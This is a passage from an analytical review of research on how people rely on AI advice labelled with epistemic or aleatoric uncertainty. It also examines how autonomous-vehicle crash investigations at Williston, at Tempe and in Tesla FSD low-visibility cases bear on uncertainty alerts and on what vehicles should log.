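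People don't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty, however. In an experiment with 185 participants, *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty* found a strong correlation between how much epistemic and how much aleatory uncertainty people perceived. Most of this research also concerns people's own uncertainty or another person's, not a machine's.

### House prices with a labelled uncertainty

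Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether knowing the kind of uncertainty changes how people rely on a machine's advice. They ran two online experiments with 80 participants each. Participants estimated a house's price from its bedrooms, bathrooms and living space, and from the area's median household income. They then saw an AI's price range and could revise their estimate.

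The measure of reliance was the weight of advice:

(revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised price − first estimate).

Suppose someone first guesses $300,000, sees an AI range whose middle is $400,000, and revises the guess to $375,000. The weight of advice is the $75,000 revision divided by the $100,000 gap, or 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts the middle of the range scores 1. Holstein and colleagues excluded answers that scored below 0 or above 1.2 because they were probably careless.

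In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the AI's uncertainty was "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and half that it was "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). A tutorial explained where this uncertainty came from, how it could be reduced and what it meant for the advice. Participants then had to pass a comprehension check, which they could repeat once, before they made estimates for 12 houses. The stated uncertainty ranged from 3 to 90 percent.

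Reliance fell as the stated uncertainty rose, but the label made no significant difference. For participants whose first estimate lay outside the AI's range, an increase in uncertainty from 0 to 100 percent would lower the weight of advice by an estimated 0.34 with the aleatoric label and 0.51 with the epistemic one. The difference between these slopes had a p-value of 0.08 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 steeper with the epistemic label to 0.02 shallower. The data are compatible with no effect of the label, or with a large one in the direction that the urn experiments suggest. Holstein and colleagues treat the steeper decline as a finding in their conclusion, which is more than this result supports.

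A participant's first guess mattered much more than the label. The weight of advice started at only about 0.30 when the guess lay inside the AI's range, compared with 0.88 when it lay outside. For guesses inside the range, the weight hardly changed as the range grew wider. Holstein and colleagues point out that because a wide range is more likely to contain any given guess, very uncertain advice can look like confirmation of what a person already believes.

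### Splitting the uncertainty in two

In the second experiment, all participants saw the AI's uncertainty as a price range for each of 16 apartments. Half of them also saw separate levels of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, each described as very low, low, high or very high. Each participant in this group saw every combination of the two levels once. Their tutorial had four parts, each followed by a comprehension check, and they could reopen it at any time during the task.

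Average reliance was nearly the same in the two groups, at 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the split display (p = 0.315). Within the split group, higher levels of either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance. The table shows the estimated change in the weight of advice when the first estimate was outside the AI's range, compared with a very low level of the same kind of uncertainty.

| Level | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
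|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. When both levels were very low, the average weight of advice was 0.88. When both were very high, it was 0.18, and the median was 0, so at least half of the answers ignored the advice.

These declines do not prove that participants paid attention to the two levels. The price range covered the overall uncertainty, so it would tend to widen when either kind increased. Someone who looked only at the range would also have relied less on the advice at high levels. The levels were relative to other cases of the same kind, so "very high" could stand for a different number of dollars in each column.

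In an exploratory analysis, Holstein and colleagues found that when uncertainty was high or very high, people rejected advice more often with the split display than with the range alone. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.026 for high aleatoric uncertainty and 0.053 for high epistemic uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the split display made people evaluate the advice more critically.

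The wording of the display is another possible cause. Participants in the split group sometimes read that an uncertainty was "very high", while the other group saw only a range of prices. A warning in words may well lead more people to reject advice, whether or not it names the kind of uncertainty. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a third group that sees the range and a single level for the total uncertainty.

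### A stronger effect in insurance costs

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) did find a difference between the two kinds. In the experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with the help of an AI. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with advice shown without uncertainty, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier account with the same task and number of participants, adds that the amount of uncertainty also mattered, since showing low uncertainty raised trust compared with showing the AI's predictions alone.

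The larger sample could explain why this experiment detected an effect and the house-price experiments did not, but it can't fully explain the effect's direction. The confidence interval in the first house-price experiment nearly rules out a steeper decline in reliance with the aleatoric label. The second is easier to reconcile with the insurance result, because average reliance fell somewhat faster as aleatoric uncertainty increased, though the difference was not significant.

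The size of the displayed uncertainties may matter more than their labels. In the medical image experiments described earlier, aleatoric estimates were on average more than five times as large as epistemic ones. If a display shows both without rescaling, people who respond only to size will appear to distrust aleatoric uncertainty more. Holstein and colleagues avoided this problem in their first experiment by using the same range of numbers under both labels.

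Each label also fits one task better than the other. A better-informed person could estimate a house's price more closely, while next year's medical costs depend on illnesses and accidents that nobody can foresee. Readers told that insurance costs are random may conclude that a prediction is hardly worth having, and may find the same explanation less convincing for a house price. This difference would be consistent with the newspaper study, in which speakers used the language of chance mostly for future events, but no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

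Participants could also misunderstand the labels. "Data uncertainty", for instance, could suggest that somebody recorded the data badly, which would be a reason to distrust everything the machine produces. The comprehension checks in the house-price experiments reduced this risk, but most people who see such a label in an ordinary product will not have been tested on it.

### What clinicians want to see

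*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians authorized to prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. It asked about an AI agent that prescribes by itself and passes a case to a clinician when its confidence is low. The survey described the two kinds of uncertainty as situations instead of naming them.

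In the aleatoric scenario, several drugs were medically defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the epistemic scenario, the agent's training data contained few patients like this one. Of the clinicians, 59.8 percent thought the two cases required a fundamentally different approach to the review, 9.8 percent saw minor differences, and 22.7 percent would have treated both cases the same way.

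The clinicians then chose what the agent should show them in each case.

| Preferred display | Aleatoric scenario | Epistemic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drug options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues interpret a clinician's choice to see only clinical data as a wish for the agent to abstain from any recommendation. Both changes between the scenarios were statistically significant, but even in the epistemic scenario fewer than half of the clinicians wanted the agent to abstain. Some clinicians asked for both displays in their written answers.

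Unlike most of the proposals described so far, the survey uses the distinction only to determine what the clinician sees after the agent hands over the case, which it does in both scenarios. LaRocco and colleagues argue that a recommendation is most dangerous when the agent has little experience with similar patients, because clinicians tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. They consider a list of options safer when the medical evidence supports each one.

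Real cases will often fit both scenarios. A patient with a rare combination of diseases may be unlike anyone in the training data, and several drugs may also be defensible. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that clinical cases often mix sources of uncertainty and that fine distinctions between them may be unstable in practice. The benchmark experiments give another reason for doubt. If an agent's epistemic estimate also rises with ordinary medical ambiguity, the agent would hide its recommendation in cases where most clinicians wanted to see the options.

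### Preferences and behaviour

The clinicians said what they wanted to see, but nobody observed them treating a patient with either display. The questionnaire also presented the two scenarios together and asked whether they were meaningfully different before asking about the display, which may have encouraged people to give different answers for each. The urn experiments showed how much a direct comparison can matter, whereas a clinician at work would usually see one case at a time.

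The clinicians distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty, while the house-price participants hardly did. Seeing both kinds together does not by itself explain the difference, because the split display in the second house-price experiment also showed both. The clinicians read a specific reason for the doubt in each case and had a separate action to choose, whereas the house-price participants read general terms and could only move their estimate closer to the advice or leave it unchanged. People may understand the distinction but have no way to express it in such a task.

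Other experiments show that people can like a display more without it changing their decisions in the same way. In the insurance task, showing uncertainty modestly improved satisfaction and perceived usefulness, even though people relied less on the predictions. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a program that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need and suggests changes to the shifts. Explaining the suggestions made them seem more useful to healthcare professionals, but did not significantly affect how many they accepted.

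The same study raises doubts about how well professionals would understand a split display without training. The forecasts came with a single range that covered both kinds of uncertainty, and Rollwagen and colleagues found that users often misinterpreted even this and that it made them less confident in their decisions. The house-price experiments excluded anyone who failed the comprehension checks, so they may overestimate how well the average user would understand a display that separates the two kinds.

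### Whether relying less was the right response

People in the house-price and insurance experiments relied less on advice when it was more uncertain, which is sensible only if their own judgement is good enough to replace it. Holstein and colleagues did not examine whether reliance was appropriate or improved the estimates. However, more uncertain advice was less accurate in the first experiment, because the researchers shifted the middle of each range away from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, up or down at random. If the stated uncertainty was 40 percent, the middle of the range was 30 percent too high or too low.

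The best weight of advice also depends on the person's own error. If the two errors are unrelated and neither side is consistently too high or too low, statisticians would weight the advice by

person's squared error ÷ (person's squared error + advice's squared error).

Suppose a participant's own estimates are typically off by 30 percent.

| Stated uncertainty | Error of the advice | Best weight of advice |
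|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6.75% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 67.5% | 0.16 |

Rejecting very uncertain advice outright would do this person little harm. In the last row, the typical error is about 27 percent with the best weight, 30 percent if the person ignores the advice, and 67.5 percent if they adopt it.

Holstein and colleagues used the same rule for the advice's error under both labels, so the label does not appear in this calculation. Participants who treated the two labels alike therefore responded correctly to the advice they received. Their behaviour is not evidence that they failed to understand the tutorial, and relying less on advice with the epistemic label would have gained them nothing.

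Outside such an experiment, the label can matter a great deal. Suppose a house has a leaking roof, a defect that typically changes the price by 25 percent, and neither the AI's estimate nor the buyer's accounts for it. The AI makes no other error, but the buyer also misjudges the market by 30 percent. The AI's uncertainty is aleatoric, yet the buyer should give its estimate a weight of 1, because the buyer's own estimate contains the same error plus another. Now suppose there is no hidden defect, and the AI is off by 25 percent because its data include few houses of this type. The buyer's 30 percent error is then unrelated to the AI's, and the best weight for the AI's estimate falls to 900 ÷ (900 + 625), or 0.59.

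As argued earlier, a person has no reason to reject a machine's advice for lacking information that the person also lacks. In the insurance experiment, participants who knew nothing about the insured person beyond what the model knew should therefore have relied less on advice with epistemic uncertainty, if they adjusted for the kind of uncertainty at all. They instead relied on it more than on advice with aleatoric uncertainty. Their response would make more sense if the displayed aleatoric uncertainty was larger and they took its size as a general sign of poor quality, but it would still not have improved their own predictions.

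Reliance is also too narrow a measure for some of these tasks. Someone who learns that next year's medical costs could be anywhere between $2,000 and $20,000 can accept the AI's average and set aside more savings. A home buyer can pay for a survey of the roof. Both are good responses to aleatoric uncertainty, but the weight of advice would not measure either.

The clinicians' preference for seeing less in the epistemic scenario is reasonable if they have information about the patient that the agent lacks. They can examine the patient, ask about earlier treatments or call a specialist. But if a clinician has never seen such a patient either, withholding the recommendation may remove one of the few pieces of information available. The survey did not ask clinicians whether they had experience of similar patients, or compare the quality of prescriptions with and without the agent's recommendation.

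*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) measured how well people decide with a display that combines the two kinds of uncertainty. The 445 participants answered two-choice questions, such as whether a student would pass a class. Those who saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty answered more accurately than those who saw only the prediction. The researchers had used the correct answers to check the uncertainty estimates beforehand, which the makers of a deployed system can't do for new cases. Even so, a display that separates the two kinds would have to improve decisions further to be worth the extra reading.

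### From advice to a moving machine

The house-price participants took a median of 13.5 minutes for the first experiment, including the tutorial and questionnaires, so they had at most about 68 seconds for each of the 12 houses. Drivers who have only a few seconds are unlikely to use a distinction that had little effect on trained people with a minute to think. But time pressure may prevent people from reasoning about probabilities without preventing them from following a simple instruction, so the experiments provide little evidence about a display that tells the driver to take over for one kind of uncertainty and brake for the other.

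The decisions also differ in form, because a buyer can move 40 percent of the way towards the AI's price, while a driver must either take over or leave the car in control. Small differences in average reliance could therefore disappear in drivers' choices, or they could matter if many drivers are close to the point of taking over.

Advice experiments also require people to make their own estimate first, and this estimate had a large effect on how participants used the advice. A driver who has been reading a phone has no such estimate when the alarm sounds and must form one while the car is moving. Participants also receive advice with every question and expect to respond to it, whereas a driver may have to notice a rare warning after half an hour of uneventful driving.

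The display that clinicians chose most often for a rare patient would be hard to reproduce in a car. An agent that abstains from prescribing can show the patient's data and wait. A car that meets an unfamiliar object can hide its guess about what the object is, but it has to keep steering or braking, and the driver can see what it is doing. Its behaviour is in effect a recommendation, which may influence the driver much as a suggested drug would influence a doctor.

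The findings apply more directly to an operator whose delivery robot has already stopped. This operator has time to read why it stopped and can choose how to respond, such as by identifying the object, turning the camera or sending a colleague. The operator may also handle several such cases a day and learn what each label means. A short description such as "object unlike the training images" or "view blocked by a van" seems more promising here than the terms "knowledge uncertainty" and "data uncertainty", because the clinicians responded to similar descriptions. Researchers would still need to test whether such descriptions help operators make better decisions.

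## Accident investigations: what either signal could have shown

In the display experiments, researchers chose when the automation would fail and what people would see. Crash investigators study unplanned failures, using the vehicle's records to establish what the system detected, what it showed the driver and how many seconds remained before the crash.

The published findings in these three cases contain no estimate of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody can check what such an estimate would have shown unless the vehicle logged it, or logged enough data to recalculate it. Any claim that either signal would have prevented these crashes is therefore an inference.

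The records can still help answer a simpler question: why a driver got no warning. The system may never have estimated its own uncertainty, or it may have had a sign of trouble and not passed it on. Engineers would need a better estimator in the first case, but only a better alert in the second.

### A truck across the road at Williston

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, in daylight, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour hit the semitrailer of a truck turning left across a highway west of Williston, Florida. The car's driver died. Using data downloaded from the car, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the driver was using the adaptive cruise control and automatic steering in Tesla's Autopilot (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017).

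The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also investigated. Habib, in *Investigation PE 16-007*, reports that the car's automatic emergency braking neither warned the driver nor braked, and that the driver took no action either. A driver who needs two seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, covers about 144 metres before stopping from 74 miles per hour. Such a driver would have needed a warning at least 4.4 seconds before the impact to prevent the collision by braking alone.

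Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path. Carmakers had developed the emergency braking of that period mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. An uncertainty estimate would not have removed this limit, because if the car's network had assigned a 50 percent probability to "truck", the braking function would still have needed a rule for trucks that cross the road.

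Engineers know before the journey starts that the system does not handle crossing traffic, so the car doesn't have to estimate this limit from camera images. A digital map shows which highways have intersections, and on those highways the car could remind the driver of the limit or refuse to switch on the automatic steering.

Kendall and Gal cited this crash as a reason to estimate uncertainty. If the car did mistake the trailer for sky, aleatoric uncertainty could have been high because the white paint had too little contrast with the bright sky, or epistemic uncertainty could have been high because the training data included few trailers seen from the side. Their argument depends on the uncertainty estimate being high several seconds before the impact, and on the braking system or the driver acting on it.

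The driver is a weak point in that argument. According to Automotive Fleet, the NTSB's finding of probable cause included the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's "inattention due to over-reliance on vehicle automation". An attentive driver would have had a large advantage over the car, because a person can easily recognise a semitrailer across a road in daylight. An inattentive driver would have needed a signal strong enough to make him look back at the road, and a small icon behind the steering wheel may not have been enough.

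Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, another Tesla hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* classes the crash as an intersection collision. By then, engineers already knew about this kind of situation. If a limit remained in the design, one would expect a repeat, although an unfilled gap in the training data could also cause one.

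### A pedestrian with a changing label at Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had equipped with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to intervene if the system failed.

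Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's statement that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path". Smart Cities Dive reports that the system's label for her alternated between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". The accounts conflict on whether the system ever labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB's own wording is the better evidence. They agree that the system could not predict her path.

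*Blind Spot*, a summary of the case published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes this to the system resetting its tracking of the object each time it changed the label. The table combines the three accounts.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed the label repeatedly and restarted the tracking each time |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around what it treated as an unmoving obstacle |
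| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator |

The resets matter because a program needs at least two positions to calculate a speed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres in half a second, which is enough to show that they are crossing the road. If the program discards the earlier position, the same person appears to be standing still. Over 5.6 seconds, a pedestrian at that speed would cover almost 8 metres, or about two traffic lanes. The system could have kept the positions while the label was still uncertain, since an object's movement doesn't depend on its label.

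Even a correct label might not have been enough. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the vehicle to react to jaywalkers, so the system did not predict that someone outside a crosswalk would cross. This was a design limit, as was the failure to handle the crossing truck at Williston.

The alert reached the operator when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 40 miles per hour, which left 0.2 seconds, too little time for anyone to respond. The drivers in the heartbeat experiment, who had a display to prepare them, took an average of 2.1 seconds to touch the controls. Under the same assumptions as for Williston, an operator at 40 miles per hour would need a warning at least 3.3 seconds before the impact. The operator in Tempe was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the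 safety drivers in each test vehicle to one.

*Blind Spot* reports that the car slowed only gradually because Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking, which were known to behave erratically. Volvo's own collision avoidance was also off while Uber's system was driving. The safety of the test therefore depended on the operator, whom the system did not alert until more than five seconds after it had detected an object.

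The changing label was itself a sign of uncertainty, and the system had it well before the 3.3-second mark. Without any new estimator, the system could have counted the changes and sounded a chime after the second or third. The chime's usefulness would depend on how often labels change in ordinary driving. If a car tracks 500 objects an hour and relabels 2 percent of them at least three times, the operator hears 10 chimes an hour, almost all of them about harmless objects. The actual rate can't be estimated from the investigators' timeline, which covers only one failure.

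The changes also don't show which kind of uncertainty was high. A person pushing a bicycle across a main road may have been rare in the training data, which would suggest epistemic uncertainty. The sensors may also have captured too little detail at night and at a distance to tell a bicycle from a vehicle, which would suggest aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction probably mattered little for this operator, because looking up was the right response to either kind and offered some chance of seeing a pedestrian on a lit road.

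Fortune reports that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That is early enough to stop from 40 miles per hour. If Uber's test was sound, the sensors could provide enough information for an earlier response. The test is much weaker evidence of how the revised software would handle another unusual pedestrian, because Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they revised it.

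### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

The third case, an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2024, covers many vehicles instead of one. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

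On 18 March 2026, the agency moved the case to a more serious stage called an engineering analysis. The document that opened it, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, including the fatal one, and lists six more recent incidents for study. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" intended to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

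Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected 3 of the 9 crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA remains concerned about both the original and updated versions.

Uncertainty caused by poor visibility seems clearly aleatoric only for a system that relies on cameras. Radar works in fog and low sun, so a car with radar may still detect a vehicle ahead when its cameras don't. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, asks for more material about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

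The degradation detector can also have gaps in its training. It has to learn what an impaired image looks like, and NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust its training and test data contained. If there were few examples of dust, the detector might classify a dusty image as clear. The driving network's uncertainty would then be aleatoric, but the detector would have failed because it was trained on too few dusty images.

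In the letter, the agency also asks Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any tests of how this affected safety. A driver looking at a phone can hear a chime but can't see a message, so the same software estimate would reach fewer drivers after the change. Tesla may have had a reason, such as complaints about false alarms.

According to the letter, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. They could have seen better than the car, as with glare in the earlier example, or just as poorly, as with fog. The letter asks for separate performance figures for fog, smoke and glare, which could help show when a handover would work and when the car should slow down.

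NHTSA has not yet reached a finding in the engineering analysis. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests. They include the requests for detailed crash data and for the list of alerts with the thresholds that trigger them. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the analysis as under way.

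### Where the trouble lay

The cases differ in how well the evidence supports each possible explanation.

| Explanation | Williston | Tempe | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or scene | Possible | Possible | Possible for the degradation detector |
| Poor sensing | Possible | Possible for the label, but the sensors detected her | Well supported |
| Limit fixed in the design | Well supported | Well supported | Plausible, because FSD uses only cameras |
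| Signal not passed on in time | No evidence | Well supported | Under investigation |

An epistemic estimate is the natural candidate for the top row and an aleatoric estimate for the one below it. Neither would necessarily respond to a design limit. A network may recognise a pedestrian with certainty while another part of the program allows for pedestrians crossing only at crosswalks. The failure monitors from the earlier simulator experiments might have given no alarm if tested on such a program, because the networks would have agreed about everything in view.

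The bottom row concerns timing and communication. In Tempe, the system had signs of trouble for several seconds, and it detected the emergency one second before it alerted the operator. A better estimate of either kind of uncertainty would not have helped if the software had handled it in the same way. Alerting the operator at the moment of detection would have gained only one second, far less than the operator needed, so only an alert based on the earlier signs could have come in time.

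### What a car would have to log

NHTSA's letter divides the system's response to a poor view into three intervals: from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. These intervals would show where a warning was delayed. Suppose fog comes into view 12 seconds before a crash, the system recognises it after 2 seconds, and the alert sounds 1 second before impact. The detector worked well, and the problem is the 9 seconds between recognition and alert. An investigator who had only a record of the alert might blame the detector.

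The letter also asks Tesla to count the visibility alerts each car produced, divided into visual, audible, and "non-driver facing" alerts, the last of which the driver would not see or hear. If the crash records contain many of the last type, the system had a signal but the driver was not shown it. If they contain none, the detector may have missed the problem.

To test the two kinds of uncertainty as well, investigators would need a wider set of records.

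| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Both estimates several times a second, before any threshold | Did either rise, and how early? |
| Each network's separate output | Did the networks agree on a wrong answer? |
| Raw sensor data and the exact software version | What would another estimator have shown? |
| Object labels, positions and tracking resets | Did the program discard useful information? |
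| Thresholds, internal alerts and displayed alerts | Did a warning exist, and what reached the driver? |
| The driver's gaze, hands and pedals | Could the driver have used the warning? |

Recording both uncertainty estimates ten times a second, at 4 bytes each, takes only 288 kilobytes of storage an hour. Raw video takes far more, so a manufacturer might keep it only for the period around a crash or sudden braking. NHTSA defines a relevant crash by whether FSD was on during the last 15 seconds, but fog can impair a camera for many minutes, so the estimates are worth keeping for the whole drive.

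With raw sensor data, engineers can calculate an uncertainty estimate that the car never computed. They could replay the recording through an ensemble of networks and see whether the networks disagree about the scene before the impact. The networks would have to be trained only on data from before the crash, since networks trained on the crash images would probably recognise them. Engineers could then add similar scenes to the training data and run the replay again. If the first reading was epistemic, it should fall, while an aleatoric reading should stay about the same. The replay would still not show how a driver would have reacted to a warning.

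Crash records alone can't show whether an alarm is useful, because they contain no false alarms. Manufacturers would also have to keep the same records for a random sample of ordinary drives. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate precisely how often an alarm would sound before such a crash. Even if it had sounded before all nine, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 66 to 100 percent.

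Investigators also have to find the right records. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes in which FSD was engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not confirmed this and that the car's logs could show what the system was doing.

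Outside researchers have less information than the regulator. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in federal crash records raise questions about how much the public can learn from them. Even if a manufacturer logged both estimates for every drive, nobody outside the company and the agency could test whether either one gave a useful warning unless the records, or at least the results of a replay, became public.
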